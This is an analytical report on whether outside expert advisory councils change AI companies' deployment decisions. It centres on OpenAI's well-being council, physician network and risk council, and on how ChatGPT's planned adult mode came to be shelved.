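# How much influence expert advisory councils have over AI deployment decisions

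## What is an expert advisory council, and how can its influence be measured?

An expert advisory council is a standing group of outside specialists whom a company consults and whose advice it may reject. Drug makers, social media platforms and game studios use such councils. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too, often for products that could hurt people, such as a chatbot that teenagers confide in. The councils advise on deployment decisions, meaning a company's choices about whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to release a product, feature, model or model output. It is hard to establish whether their advice changes those decisions, partly because much of it is confidential.

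In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced a council of researchers and clinicians who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. According to the announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members advise the company, pose questions and help define what healthy interactions with AI look like. They cannot stop a product from being released, and OpenAI states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

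### Who counts as an adviser

An expert advisory council consists of outsiders and has no binding power, meaning it cannot make decisions that the company must follow. Writers on the subject often use a wider term. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an "ethics board" as any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which also includes committees of a company's own employees and bodies with binding power.

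Some bodies have both binding and advisory powers. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review how it moderates Facebook and Instagram. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but not its broader policy recommendations. Meta has promised to reply publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*. When it makes these recommendations, the board is an advisory council, and Meta has accepted a duty to respond, which is an obligation to answer advice publicly, with reasons, by a deadline.

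A committee of the board of directors has more power than an advisory council. Its members are directors, who oversee management and can replace senior executives, as Schuett and colleagues point out, whereas advisers cannot make the directors follow their advice.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as a rigorous check by outsiders who can see much of what an AI developer keeps private. They test whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. An auditor can therefore find that a company has broken its own rules, while an adviser can find only that it is making a mistake, which is easier for the company to dismiss. OpenAI has recently added something closer to auditing. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes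 a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under terms that cover publication and conflicts of interest.

A regulator's panel advises a government agency, and the company has to take the agency's legal powers into account. Medicine also has the data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who see a clinical trial's interim results by treatment group and advise whether to continue the trial.

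Expert labour is also different from advice, though publicity about "working with experts" tends to blur the two. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a network of more than 250 physicians who have practised in 60 countries and helped evaluate how well AI systems handle health questions. More than 90 of them had contributed to research on how the company's models should behave in mental health contexts. This work may well change a model more than a council meeting does, since it feeds into tests and training, but writing a test question does not give a doctor a regular opportunity to argue against releasing the product.

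The distinctions matter when grading a company's governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores outside auditors, board risk committees and other governing bodies as separate items. One company's framework mentioned external experts but none of these bodies, and it received 10% for external auditors and no credit for oversight.

### Where advice can enter a launch

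A typical launch begins as a proposal. Managers commit staff, money and perhaps a public date, engineers build and test the product, executives decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the company then releases the product and monitors the results. AI models often pass through an extra stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment (use inside the company) and external deployment. OpenAI also introduced a mandatory evaluation of its Astra model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before broader internal use. So a company can face a deployment decision well before the public hears of the product.

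Advice is easiest for a company to follow before it has committed to a product, when it has no finished work to abandon and can still decide not to build the product at all. OpenAI began consulting individual experts on parental controls fairly early, asking them which controls to build first. It had already decided to have controls, though, so the experts were advising on the order in which to build them and how to do it.

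Experts who test a model can demonstrate a failure, which is usually more persuasive than predicting one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists expert consultations and red-teaming, in which human experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability.

Just before release, someone must accept the remaining risk. Under the same framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers that risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and from external experts "as available and appropriate". That wording allows the company to proceed without external advice. By this stage, refusing to release the product would disrupt schedules and commitments to customers, so an adviser who might have persuaded the company to drop the idea a year earlier may now be able to secure only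 a delay or an age limit.

Advice given after release can still lead a company to withdraw a system or improve the next version. It can draw on evidence of actual harm, but some of that harm will already have happened. Many of the Oversight Board's recommendations come at this stage because they concern rules and tools Meta already uses.

### What to compare

Councils in different industries differ in their details, but they can be compared on four points. A council's mandate is the written statement of which questions it may take up and what its conclusions oblige the company to do. Access covers what the advisers see, such as unreleased products, test results, launch dates and staff, and how early they see it. Disclosure is what the public learns of the advice, the company's answer and the advisers' terms of service. The fourth point is the record of decisions changed by the council's advice,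 which needs careful grading because a council can have an admirable mandate without having changed any decisions.

One rating captures the size of the change. The examples in the table are invented and concern a chatbot for bereaved people.

| Size of change | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No trace | The company launches, and nobody can tell whether advice played any part |
| 1 | Consulted only | It thanks its advisers and launches the version it had already built |
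| 2 | Details changed | It rewrites the warning that users see on opening the app |
| 3 | Launch delayed or restricted | It waits six months, or admits only adults |
| 4 | Launch stopped | It abandons the product |

The other rating measures how strong the evidence is that advice caused the change. The strongest evidence is a record from the decision-maker that links a specific change to specific advice. Participants' reports are weaker, and inference from timing is the weakest (for example, the advisers objected in March and the company cancelled in April). The ratings have to stay separate because timing may be the only evidence that advice caused a cancelled launch.

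For example, OpenAI wrote in its announcement of parental controls that experts' feedback "shaped the tone of the messages" that parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. This is a change of size 2, documented by the decision-maker. The documentation is thin, though, because the announcement includes no earlier draft, so readers can't tell how much the tone changed.

The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* provides a precedent for this kind of grading. It sorts Meta's progress into seven categories and separates changes demonstrated by published information from changes that Meta only reports. These categories show whether Meta did what the board recommended, but not whether the board influenced the decision, since Meta might have made the same change anyway.

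### Influence as a difference between two chances

The standard way to account for what would have happened anyway goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl. His 1957 paper *The Concept of Power* measures one actor's power over another as the probability of a response if the first actor does something, minus the probability of the same response if the actor does not. Suppose the US Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president makes a televised appeal for the increase, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The president's power over the Senate in this case is 0.3.

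Advisers who warn against a launch are trying to lower a probability, so the subtraction runs the other way:

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{launch as planned} \mid \text{no advice}) - P(\text{launch as planned} \mid \text{advice})$$

Suppose a company plans to launch a companion chatbot, but its investors dislike the project and its engineers cannot fix a serious fault. Cancellation is already 70% likely when the advisory council meets. The advisers object unanimously and forcefully, and the chance of cancellation rises to 80%. If the company can only launch as planned or cancel, the advice has reduced the chance of launch from 30% to 20%. The effect of the advice is this change of 10 percentage points, however forceful the objection was.

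Suppose the company cancels the product. The council's advice may have made little difference, even if headlines credit the experts. Out of 100 companies in this position, suppose 80 would cancel after hearing the advice and 70 would have cancelled without it. The advice then accounts for 10 of the 80 cancellations, or one in eight, assuming it never provokes a company into launching. A less prominent council might cut the chance of a launch from 90% to 50%. That is four times the influence, a drop of 40 percentage points instead of 10, but the product would still launch half the time and the council would look powerless.

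Dahl used negative values for requests that provoke the opposite response. If a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead, the father has a kind of power, but in the wrong direction. In another example, which is more relevant to councils, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor doesn't change that chance, so the request has no influence. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in 100. The professor wants the same thing both times, but the threat gives the student a reason to care. The equivalent for advisers is leverage, meaning the features of their position that create bad consequences for ignoring their advice. Schuett and colleagues list several sources of pressure that need no legal power, including publishing the advice, resigning, and support from employees or shareholders.

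The formula doesn't account for the size of a change. A council that always persuaded the company to reword one sentence of a warning would score the maximum 100 points, because no launch would have gone ahead "as planned". Dahl saw no satisfactory way to combine how much an actor changes with how probable the change is, which is a good reason to report the size of a change on its own scale.

The larger difficulty is that a company makes each decision only once, either with the advice or without it, so one of the two probabilities is always an estimate. Two of Dahl's conditions at least rule out weak cases: the advice must come before the decision, and the advisers must have some connection to the people who decide.

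Beyond that, researchers have to borrow methods from the study of lobbying, which Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorts into three kinds. They can reconstruct the chain of events from request to outcome, which tends to understate influence because links are missing. They can ask participants and observers who had influence, which measures perceptions. Or they can compare the outcome with what the group wanted, which tends to overstate influence. By this last method, the council in the invented case above would count as fully influential, because it wanted a cancellation and got one. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success also depend on whether they account for a "reversion point", broadly what would have happened otherwise.

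### Why the public record misleads

Researchers can study only the cases that come to light, and these are a skewed sample because successful advice often leaves no visible trace. In October 2020 a committee of about 20 people at Google's cloud business voted unanimously against building an AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. It then ruled out all such creditworthiness deals until it could resolve its concerns about bias. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), which drew on interviews with ethics chiefs at Google, Microsoft and IBM, made the decision public nearly a year later. The committee members were employees and executives with more authority than outside advisers have, but outside advice that stops a product is also hard to detect, because there is no launch to investigate. Dür warns that researchers who find no proof of influence in such cases may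 wrongly conclude that there was none.

Disagreements between advisers and companies become public more easily than agreements do. Outsiders learned from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT in January 2026. Public resignations also reach the press. A collection of famous cases will therefore overrepresent disputes, and probably defeats, since advisers who got their way have little reason to complain to a journalist.

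An adviser's influence can also be overestimated if the adviser gets credit for decisions the company had already made. Dahl described a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. Judged by the voting record, this "chameleon" looks like the most powerful member of the chamber. An adviser who recommends what the company was about to do looks powerful for the same reason, and the company may gladly credit the adviser because expert backing makes a product seem carefully developed.

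Interviews might not expose exaggerated claims of influence. Dür notes that lobbying groups tend to claim impact while decision-makers deny outside influence, so their accounts conflict. A company and its advisers, however, may both prefer to say that the advice mattered. Meta guards against this to some extent with a response category called "Work Meta Already Does". It used that category in November 2025 to respond when the Oversight Board recommended a process to ensure that moderation can cope whenever Meta introduces a new type of content. A company without such a category could have reported the same work as accepted advice.

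Influence is hardest to detect when people anticipate objections and adjust their plans before anyone speaks. In a company, a product manager who expects the well-being council to hate an idea may not propose it. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials probably anticipate the farm lobby's reaction to any reform and draft accordingly. Even for interest groups, little is known about how far they get what they want without actively lobbying, according to *Structural lobbying power?* (2026).

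Product managers may drop an idea because they expect the council to object. Whether this counts as influence depends on the comparison. It doesn't count if the company is compared with itself on a day when its council stayed quiet, because the council gave no advice, but it counts in full if the comparison is with a company that never had a council. The comparison with no council is the fairer test of whether the council is worth having, and public records help least with it. Only the product managers know what they left out of their proposals, and someone would have to ask them while they still remember accurately.

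## What can AI companies' advisers see, say and decide?

An AI company may consult several groups of outsiders at once, on quite different terms. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI meets to discuss how ChatGPT affects people. Its Global Physician Network, which had more than 260 licensed physicians by May 2026 according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), helps shape and test the models' answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes plans for a third group, the Frontier Risk Council, made up of computer security specialists.

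| | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Global Physician Network | Frontier Risk Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise on product, research and policy decisions; help define healthy interactions with AI | Shape and test model behaviour in health and mental health | Advise on where useful capability ends and potential misuse begins |
| Members | Eight in October 2025, six by June 2026 | More than 260 physicians across 60 countries | Security practitioners; no names in the announcement |
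| Access | Regular check-ins, recurring meetings, contact with OpenAI's teams | Responses from ChatGPT, which some members test | "Close collaboration" with OpenAI's teams |
| Pay and confidentiality | No terms in the announcements | No terms in the announcements | No terms in the announcement |
| Right to publish advice | No terms in the announcements | No terms in the announcements | No terms in the announcement |
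| Effects OpenAI claims | Order of parental controls, tone of alerts to parents, trusted contact feature | Safety research, model training, trusted contact feature | None when OpenAI announced the plan |

Without seeing these advisers' terms of appointment, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI pays them, what they have promised to keep secret, or whether they may publish advice that the company rejects. This makes their silence after a launch hard to interpret. An adviser who was free to speak but didn't probably had no grave objection, but the public can infer nothing from the silence of an adviser who signed a strict confidentiality agreement.

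Paying advisers is less of a problem in itself. Experts usually charge for their time, and an unpaid adviser might have little time to read test results. But it would help to know how much an adviser would lose if the company did not renew the appointment.

### The well-being council's terms

OpenAI had consulted many of the council's members informally before it appointed them. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had begun convening a council earlier that year, and it published the members' names on 14 October. At the first formal session, held in person the week before the names were published, members heard about OpenAI's current work on well-being and met the teams they would advise.

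The September text gave the council a fairly broad mandate to advise on "product, research, and policy decisions" and to help define and measure well-being, set priorities and design future safeguards. In October OpenAI described recurring meetings on how AI should behave in complex or sensitive situations and what guardrails would best support users. Under either description the council could discuss a launch, but neither obliges OpenAI to bring one to the council, wait for its view or respond to it. Members have no assurance that they will hear about a product while its design can still change.

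Advisers sometimes hear about products before release. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council on a planned adult mode, which the members unanimously opposed, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. This does not show that members routinely see test results or launch dates, and OpenAI has promised them neither in its announcements.

OpenAI chose the members of its Expert Council itself. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the original eight. David Bickham studies young people's use of social media, and Mathilde Cerioli works on children's cognitive and emotional development. Munmun De Choudhury uses computational methods to study technology and mental health, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary creates digital games for mental health, and David Mohr researches how technology can help treat depression and anxiety. Robert Ross is a paediatrician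 who went on to run a large health foundation. The other two were Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford.

A copy of OpenAI's announcement stored in June 2026 names only six people, leaving out Johansen and Przybylski. The page is still dated 14 October 2025 and still calls the members an "initial group", so a new reader would have no sign that there were once eight. OpenAI gives no date or reason for the change on the page. The two may have resigned or completed short fixed terms, or OpenAI may have made an editorial decision not to list them.

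The council's best-known act was opposing adult mode in January. Because the date is missing, outsiders also can't tell whether eight people opposed it or six, or whether either of the two missing members took part.

The council's membership limits what it can say with authority. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, a news report from October 2025, pointed out a gap in the original membership. OpenAI can get that expertise elsewhere, and it does work with clinicians who specialise in crisis intervention. But the council could still discuss self-harm alerts without a member whose main field is suicide prevention.

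Ross had previously served on a commission that advised OpenAI on its philanthropic work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*. Earlier service might help an adviser know whom to call when something looks wrong. But OpenAI had also seen how Ross gave advice before inviting him again, and a company that can choose its critics may prefer the ones it finds comfortable. Outsiders can't see whether either effect is present in this case.

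Most of the members' public statements so far are ones OpenAI chose to publish. When it launched the trusted contact feature in May 2026, OpenAI quoted De Choudhury, who was "encouraged by" the feature and called it a step towards human empowerment. The council's objection to adult mode reached the public through a newspaper. Both may well be sincere expert judgements, but only the favourable one appeared in a product announcement. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to keep "sharing what comes out of this work", but it gave no schedule and did not say whether that would include disagreements.

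### The product changes OpenAI credits to experts

OpenAI's claims about the council's influence concern parental controls and trusted contact. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI said that within a month parents would be able to link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over, use age-appropriate rules to control how ChatGPT responded to the teenager, switch off features such as memory, and get an alert if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress.

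OpenAI says that it consulted individual members of the council about which controls to build first. This establishes that a consultation took place but not that it changed the order, because OpenAI has not said what order it had in mind beforehand or whether any control moved up the list. On the 0 to 4 scale for the size of a change, the claim scores 1 (consulted only), and the evidence comes from the decision-maker. The score could rise to 2 if a dated list from before the consultation had the controls in a different order from the one in which they appeared.

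Digital Watch gave the council more credit for the same episode, writing that it had "already influenced" how OpenAI prioritised the controls. By OpenAI's own, narrower account, the company consulted members individually while the council was still being formed. Even if their advice changed the order of the controls, that would be little evidence of what the members can achieve when they meet and take a position together.

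The claim about the tone of the alerts is stronger and describes a change of size 2, though it is thinly documented. OpenAI wanted the messages to feel caring and respectful to both the teenager and the family. Tone matters because a parent who reads an accusatory alert may start an argument with a child who needs comfort. But OpenAI does not credit the council with the earlier, larger decision to monitor teenagers' conversations for distress and tell their parents.

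Work on the alerts may have continued after parents began receiving them. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI*, a set of notes from the spring of 2026 on a meeting between OpenAI and online-safety organisations from across Europe, reports that "the group" is looking at how to notify parents if their teenager is in distress. The controls had launched about half a year earlier. The notes mention both the council and the physician network just before that sentence, so "the group" could be either. If OpenAI's staff described the two bodies this loosely to outsiders, it would be unwise to rely on any claim that one of them in particular caused a change.

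ChatGPT's trusted contact feature has a better-documented history. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish that review within an hour. If the staff share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

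OpenAI had publicly listed the idea as a priority by 2 September 2025, before it had named any council members. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described the company as "working closely with" experts from the council and the physician network on the feature. When the feature launched in May, OpenAI described it as "informed by" these experts and also credited the American Psychological Association, a professional body.

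One of the council's future members may have suggested the idea, since OpenAI had been talking to many of them for months by then. But OpenAI has not said so, nor has it said which features of the design came from advisers. Some features, such as the user's freedom to remove the contact at any time, look like something a psychologist would ask for, but inferring influence from what experts would probably want tends to overstate it. Trusted contact therefore gets a 1 for size, with OpenAI's own statements as evidence of the consultation. It would get a 2 if OpenAI showed that an adviser had, for instance, persuaded it to leave out the transcript.

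In the same February update, OpenAI also reported that a California court had brought together several lawsuits about ChatGPT and users' mental health, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. A company facing such lawsuits has its own reasons to build a crisis feature. If, for illustration, OpenAI was 90% likely to launch something like trusted contact without the council and 95% likely with it, the council raised the chance of a launch by 5 percentage points, even if it had considerable influence on the details.

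All of these changes concern protective features that OpenAI had decided to build and that well-being experts could be expected to support, so they offer little evidence about what happens when the company and its advisers disagree. It is much harder for an adviser to ask the company to give up a profitable product than to help word an alert the company already wants.

### Clinicians who shape and test the models

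The Global Physician Network is more than thirty times the size of the original council and does different work. Its members have helped with evaluations, including a set of tests called HealthBench. Those who had contributed to OpenAI's mental health research by September 2025 came from 30 countries and included psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. OpenAI says their input "directly informs" safety research, model training and other interventions. In September 2025, it was also recruiting others with expertise in eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health. A smaller group within the network tests how ChatGPT responds in real-world situations.

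Clinicians had a similar role in a benchmark (a standard set of test cases with a scoring method) that OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. Most earlier mental health evaluations focused on emergencies, but this one also covers more ordinary conversations, such as those with users who are having relationship difficulties, coping with everyday stress or trying to support somebody else.

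Suppose, for example, that a user tells a chatbot she has stopped taking her antidepressants because she feels fine, and the chatbot congratulates her. A psychiatrist marks the reply down because it doesn't ask whether she has spoken to her doctor. If the developer builds that judgement into a test, it can check every later model on the same case. If it uses the judgement in training, the model may learn to ask. In this way, the psychiatrist can affect a very large number of conversations without attending a meeting or persuading an executive.

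OpenAI's general statements about the network would justify a rating of 2 (documented by the decision-maker), although they don't link particular changes to particular physicians. An open benchmark makes the effect easier to check because outsiders can run it on a new model and see whether the answers have improved. They have no comparable way to check what a council said in a private meeting.

But clinicians who test a chatbot's answers can improve how it responds to a lonely teenager without being asked whether teenagers should have the chatbot at all. A benchmark gives them some say over a release only if the company commits to holding back any model that scores below a threshold, and even then much depends on who sets the threshold. The council has far less influence over what the model says, but its mandate at least allows a member to say that a product is a bad idea.

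Large numbers of experts can obscure this difference. In the trusted contact announcement, OpenAI mentions the physician network, the council, the psychological association and more than 170 mental health experts who worked on responses to distress. OpenAI reports only that they helped with particular parts of ChatGPT, but a casual reader could easily think that hundreds of specialists had approved it.

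### Do any of these advisers have a role in releases?

On paper, the Frontier Risk Council looks closest to deployment decisions. OpenAI announced it in December 2025, when its models were quickly improving at capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into practice computer systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model might be able to produce working attacks on well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex intrusions.

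The council's members would advise on the boundary between responsible capability and potential misuse, first in cybersecurity and later in other fields. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to give vetted defenders stronger capabilities than other customers, and admitted it was still working out which capabilities to restrict. That is nearly the same question the council would advise on. If the council's advice settled who could use a dangerous capability, it would restrict a launch, which is a change of size 3.

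But OpenAI did not give the council that job. It said the members' advice would inform "our evaluations and safeguards" and did not mention a role in decisions about access or release. The announcement named no members and gave no starting date, but promised to share more soon. Until there is a record of the council meeting and advising, its influence on releases can't be rated above 0.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, its main published procedure for severe risks, says that the company "may" seek independent expert opinions to help its internal Safety Advisory Group assess a proposed deployment. The experts would therefore be advising other advisers, and only if OpenAI chose to consult them. The framework mentions neither the Frontier Risk Council nor the well-being council. Only insiders, including the general counsel and the heads of the safety teams, may propose changes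 to it, and major changes go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors.

The well-being council would have a marginal role under the framework anyway, because the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The severe harms it addresses include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that made thousands of isolated people more dependent on it could do serious damage without causing such an incident. Harmful manipulation is the closest category to the council's concerns, but OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference, and the company thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand.

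So a psychologist worried about emotional dependence is not guaranteed a role in this procedure before a launch. OpenAI may handle such worries elsewhere, and it tightened its release reviews in autumn 2026, after writing the framework. It has also created more specialised bodies, including a mathematics group. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that group's role is to guide the review and communication of new AI results.

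Another body, the "Mission Advisory Council", is known mainly by its name. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to this council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote to all three because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", which would be unusual for a purely advisory body. They don't explain who sits on the council or what it can decide, so its name alone is poor evidence of power over releases.

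The letter is more informative about access. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else and rely on outside experts to work out how to address them. They say they believed their own dealings with outsiders fell within their jobs, that internal policies were changing as they worked, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and they were mainly referring to safety organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models. But advisory council members depend on employees for information in much the same way. They can ask whether a product has failed its tests, but an employee who is unsure what the company allows may decide it is safer not to answer.

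## Did OpenAI's well-being council stop ChatGPT's adult mode?

OpenAI's well-being council unanimously objected to ChatGPT's planned adult mode in January 2026, and by the end of March the company had put the feature on hold indefinitely. The council may well have contributed to that decision, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI would have launched adult mode without its advice. Investors and employees had also objected, engineers were struggling to make the feature safe, and OpenAI dropped other consumer products the same week it put adult mode on hold.

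### From promise to indefinite hold

OpenAI had been considering erotica for well over a year before it appointed the council. In May 2024 it wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly let users generate "NSFW" (not safe for work) material, including erotica, in age-appropriate contexts, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. On 14 October 2025, only hours after the company unveiled the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults", starting in December. Altman had not warned employees about the post, and the timing added to their frustration, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

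Before the council's January meeting, OpenAI had already delayed adult mode once, missing its December date, and had begun turning back to its main product. In December, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on the core ChatGPT experience through the first quarter of 2026, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. At a briefing that month, an executive said adult mode would arrive in the same quarter, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*.

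At that meeting OpenAI briefed the members on the project's progress. The Journal described them as "unanimous—and furious" when OpenAI said it was going ahead despite their concerns, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). Work continued afterwards, and in February the technology site Android Authority found evidence that OpenAI was developing a feature called "Naughty chats".

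In early March OpenAI postponed the launch without giving a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", such as gains in intelligence and personalisation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults. The Journal made the council's objection public in mid-March. OpenAI then still hoped to launch in about a month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*.

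On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper it wanted to do long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding. When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears neither to have launched adult mode nor to have formally cancelled it. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project had no launch date, that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that OpenAI had not ruled the idea out. Meanwhile, OpenAI has been separating teenagers' accounts from adults' more thoroughly. In August it introduced a stricter teen mode and said it would try to enrol all young users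 automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a help page from the autumn, explains how an account loses its teen protections once the company identifies the holder as an adult. The page does not mention erotica, but an adult mode would need the same system for telling adults from teenagers, so reviving the project may now be easier than it was in March.

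### The arguments over erotica

The advisers' main worries were that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, that minors would find ways around any age barrier, and that sexual intimacy would deepen an attachment that was already dangerous for some users. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", pointing to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

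Altman defended adult mode as a matter of personal freedom. The day after the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that society already sets similar boundaries with R-rated films. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also promised to keep banning content that harms others and to treat users in a mental health crisis differently. In the original post, quoted by 404 Media, Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without such problems.

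OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Altman suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

The comparison with films fits some of the advisers' worries better than others. A film is the same for every viewer and does not reply, whereas a chatbot can adapt to one lonely person for months. But most adults who read erotica come to no harm, and a ban would be hard to defend if only a small minority were at risk. The dispute over dependence is therefore about both how much risk adults should be allowed to take and how large that risk is, and nobody had good data on its size.

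The worry about minors is different because Altman could accept it and still believe that adults should be free to read erotica. He would only have to agree that OpenAI does not know which of its users are adults.

OpenAI did make the plan more cautious. Adult mode would at first offer erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video, and a spokesperson called the planned content "smut" rather than pornography. The company was also training its models to discourage exclusive emotional bonds and encourage users to maintain real-world relationships, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. The council had worried about dependence, so its members may have influenced this training. But none of the press accounts credits them, and OpenAI's own employees had also warned about emotional dependence, compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme material.

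### How many minors might have got through?

OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It began introducing this system on 20 January 2026, according to Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. At one stage in testing, the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Journal also reported an internal estimate that roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Together these figures give

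$$0.12 \times 100\text{ million} = 12\text{ million}$$

So the system might have treated up to about 12 million minors a week as adults, though probably far fewer of them would have gone on to have erotic chats.

The calculation assumes that the error rate in that test would apply to the whole under-18 population at launch. OpenAI might have improved the system by then, or the system might have done worse with real teenagers than with the test sample. It also assumes that every minor's protection depends on the prediction, although users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 get the safeguards automatically. If 40 million did so, the same error rate among the other 60 million would misclassify 7.2 million as adults. But teenagers who lie about their age may behave more like adults online, so the system could misclassify them more often.

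A minor mistaken for an adult might still not have gained access to adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the app's code included plans for an age verification step for users aged 18 and over. A strict identity check would have kept out many of the 12 million. It would not have stopped teenagers using a parent's account, but the calculation doesn't include them.

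Some reports instead give an error rate of about 10%. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* puts it at over 10%, and Newser describes it as the share of users the system misclassifies. That is a different measure because it includes adults mistaken for teenagers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so a 10% error rate would mean 90 million mistakes. Even if 12 million of those were minors treated as adults, the other 78 million would be adults treated as minors.

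OpenAI could let fewer minors through by treating every doubtful account as a teenager's, but that would shut out even more adults, some of whom were already complaining. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Even if both claims are true, an error rate that is tolerable for a filter on violent stories may be far too high for a product that offers sexual conversation.

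### Why did OpenAI retreat?

Most accounts of the retreat draw on the same two newspaper investigations, by the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, so agreement among outlets is not independent confirmation. Both investigations relied heavily on unnamed sources. One of the fullest accounts is The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

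| Account | Basis | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early March | Spokesperson's statement | Work that was a higher priority for more users |
| OpenAI, late March | Statement to the Financial Times | Need for long-term research before a decision |
| NDTV | Wall Street Journal | Competing priorities, internal caution and technical problems |
| heise online | Financial Times | Criticism from investors and internal resistance, reportedly decisive |
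| *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* | Financial Times | Pushback from staff and investors |
| The Next Web | Financial Times | Pushback from staff, advisers and investors, with the investors' objection possibly decisive |
| Axios | Outside analysts and its own reporting | A turn to business products and revenue; public pressure over child safety |

Some headlines about the shelving of adult mode mention the advisers, but summaries of the Financial Times report mostly attribute the pressure to staff and investors. The Decoder, for example, names advisers in its headline, but the article says the decision followed concerns from employees and investors, and then mentions the council's earlier opposition.

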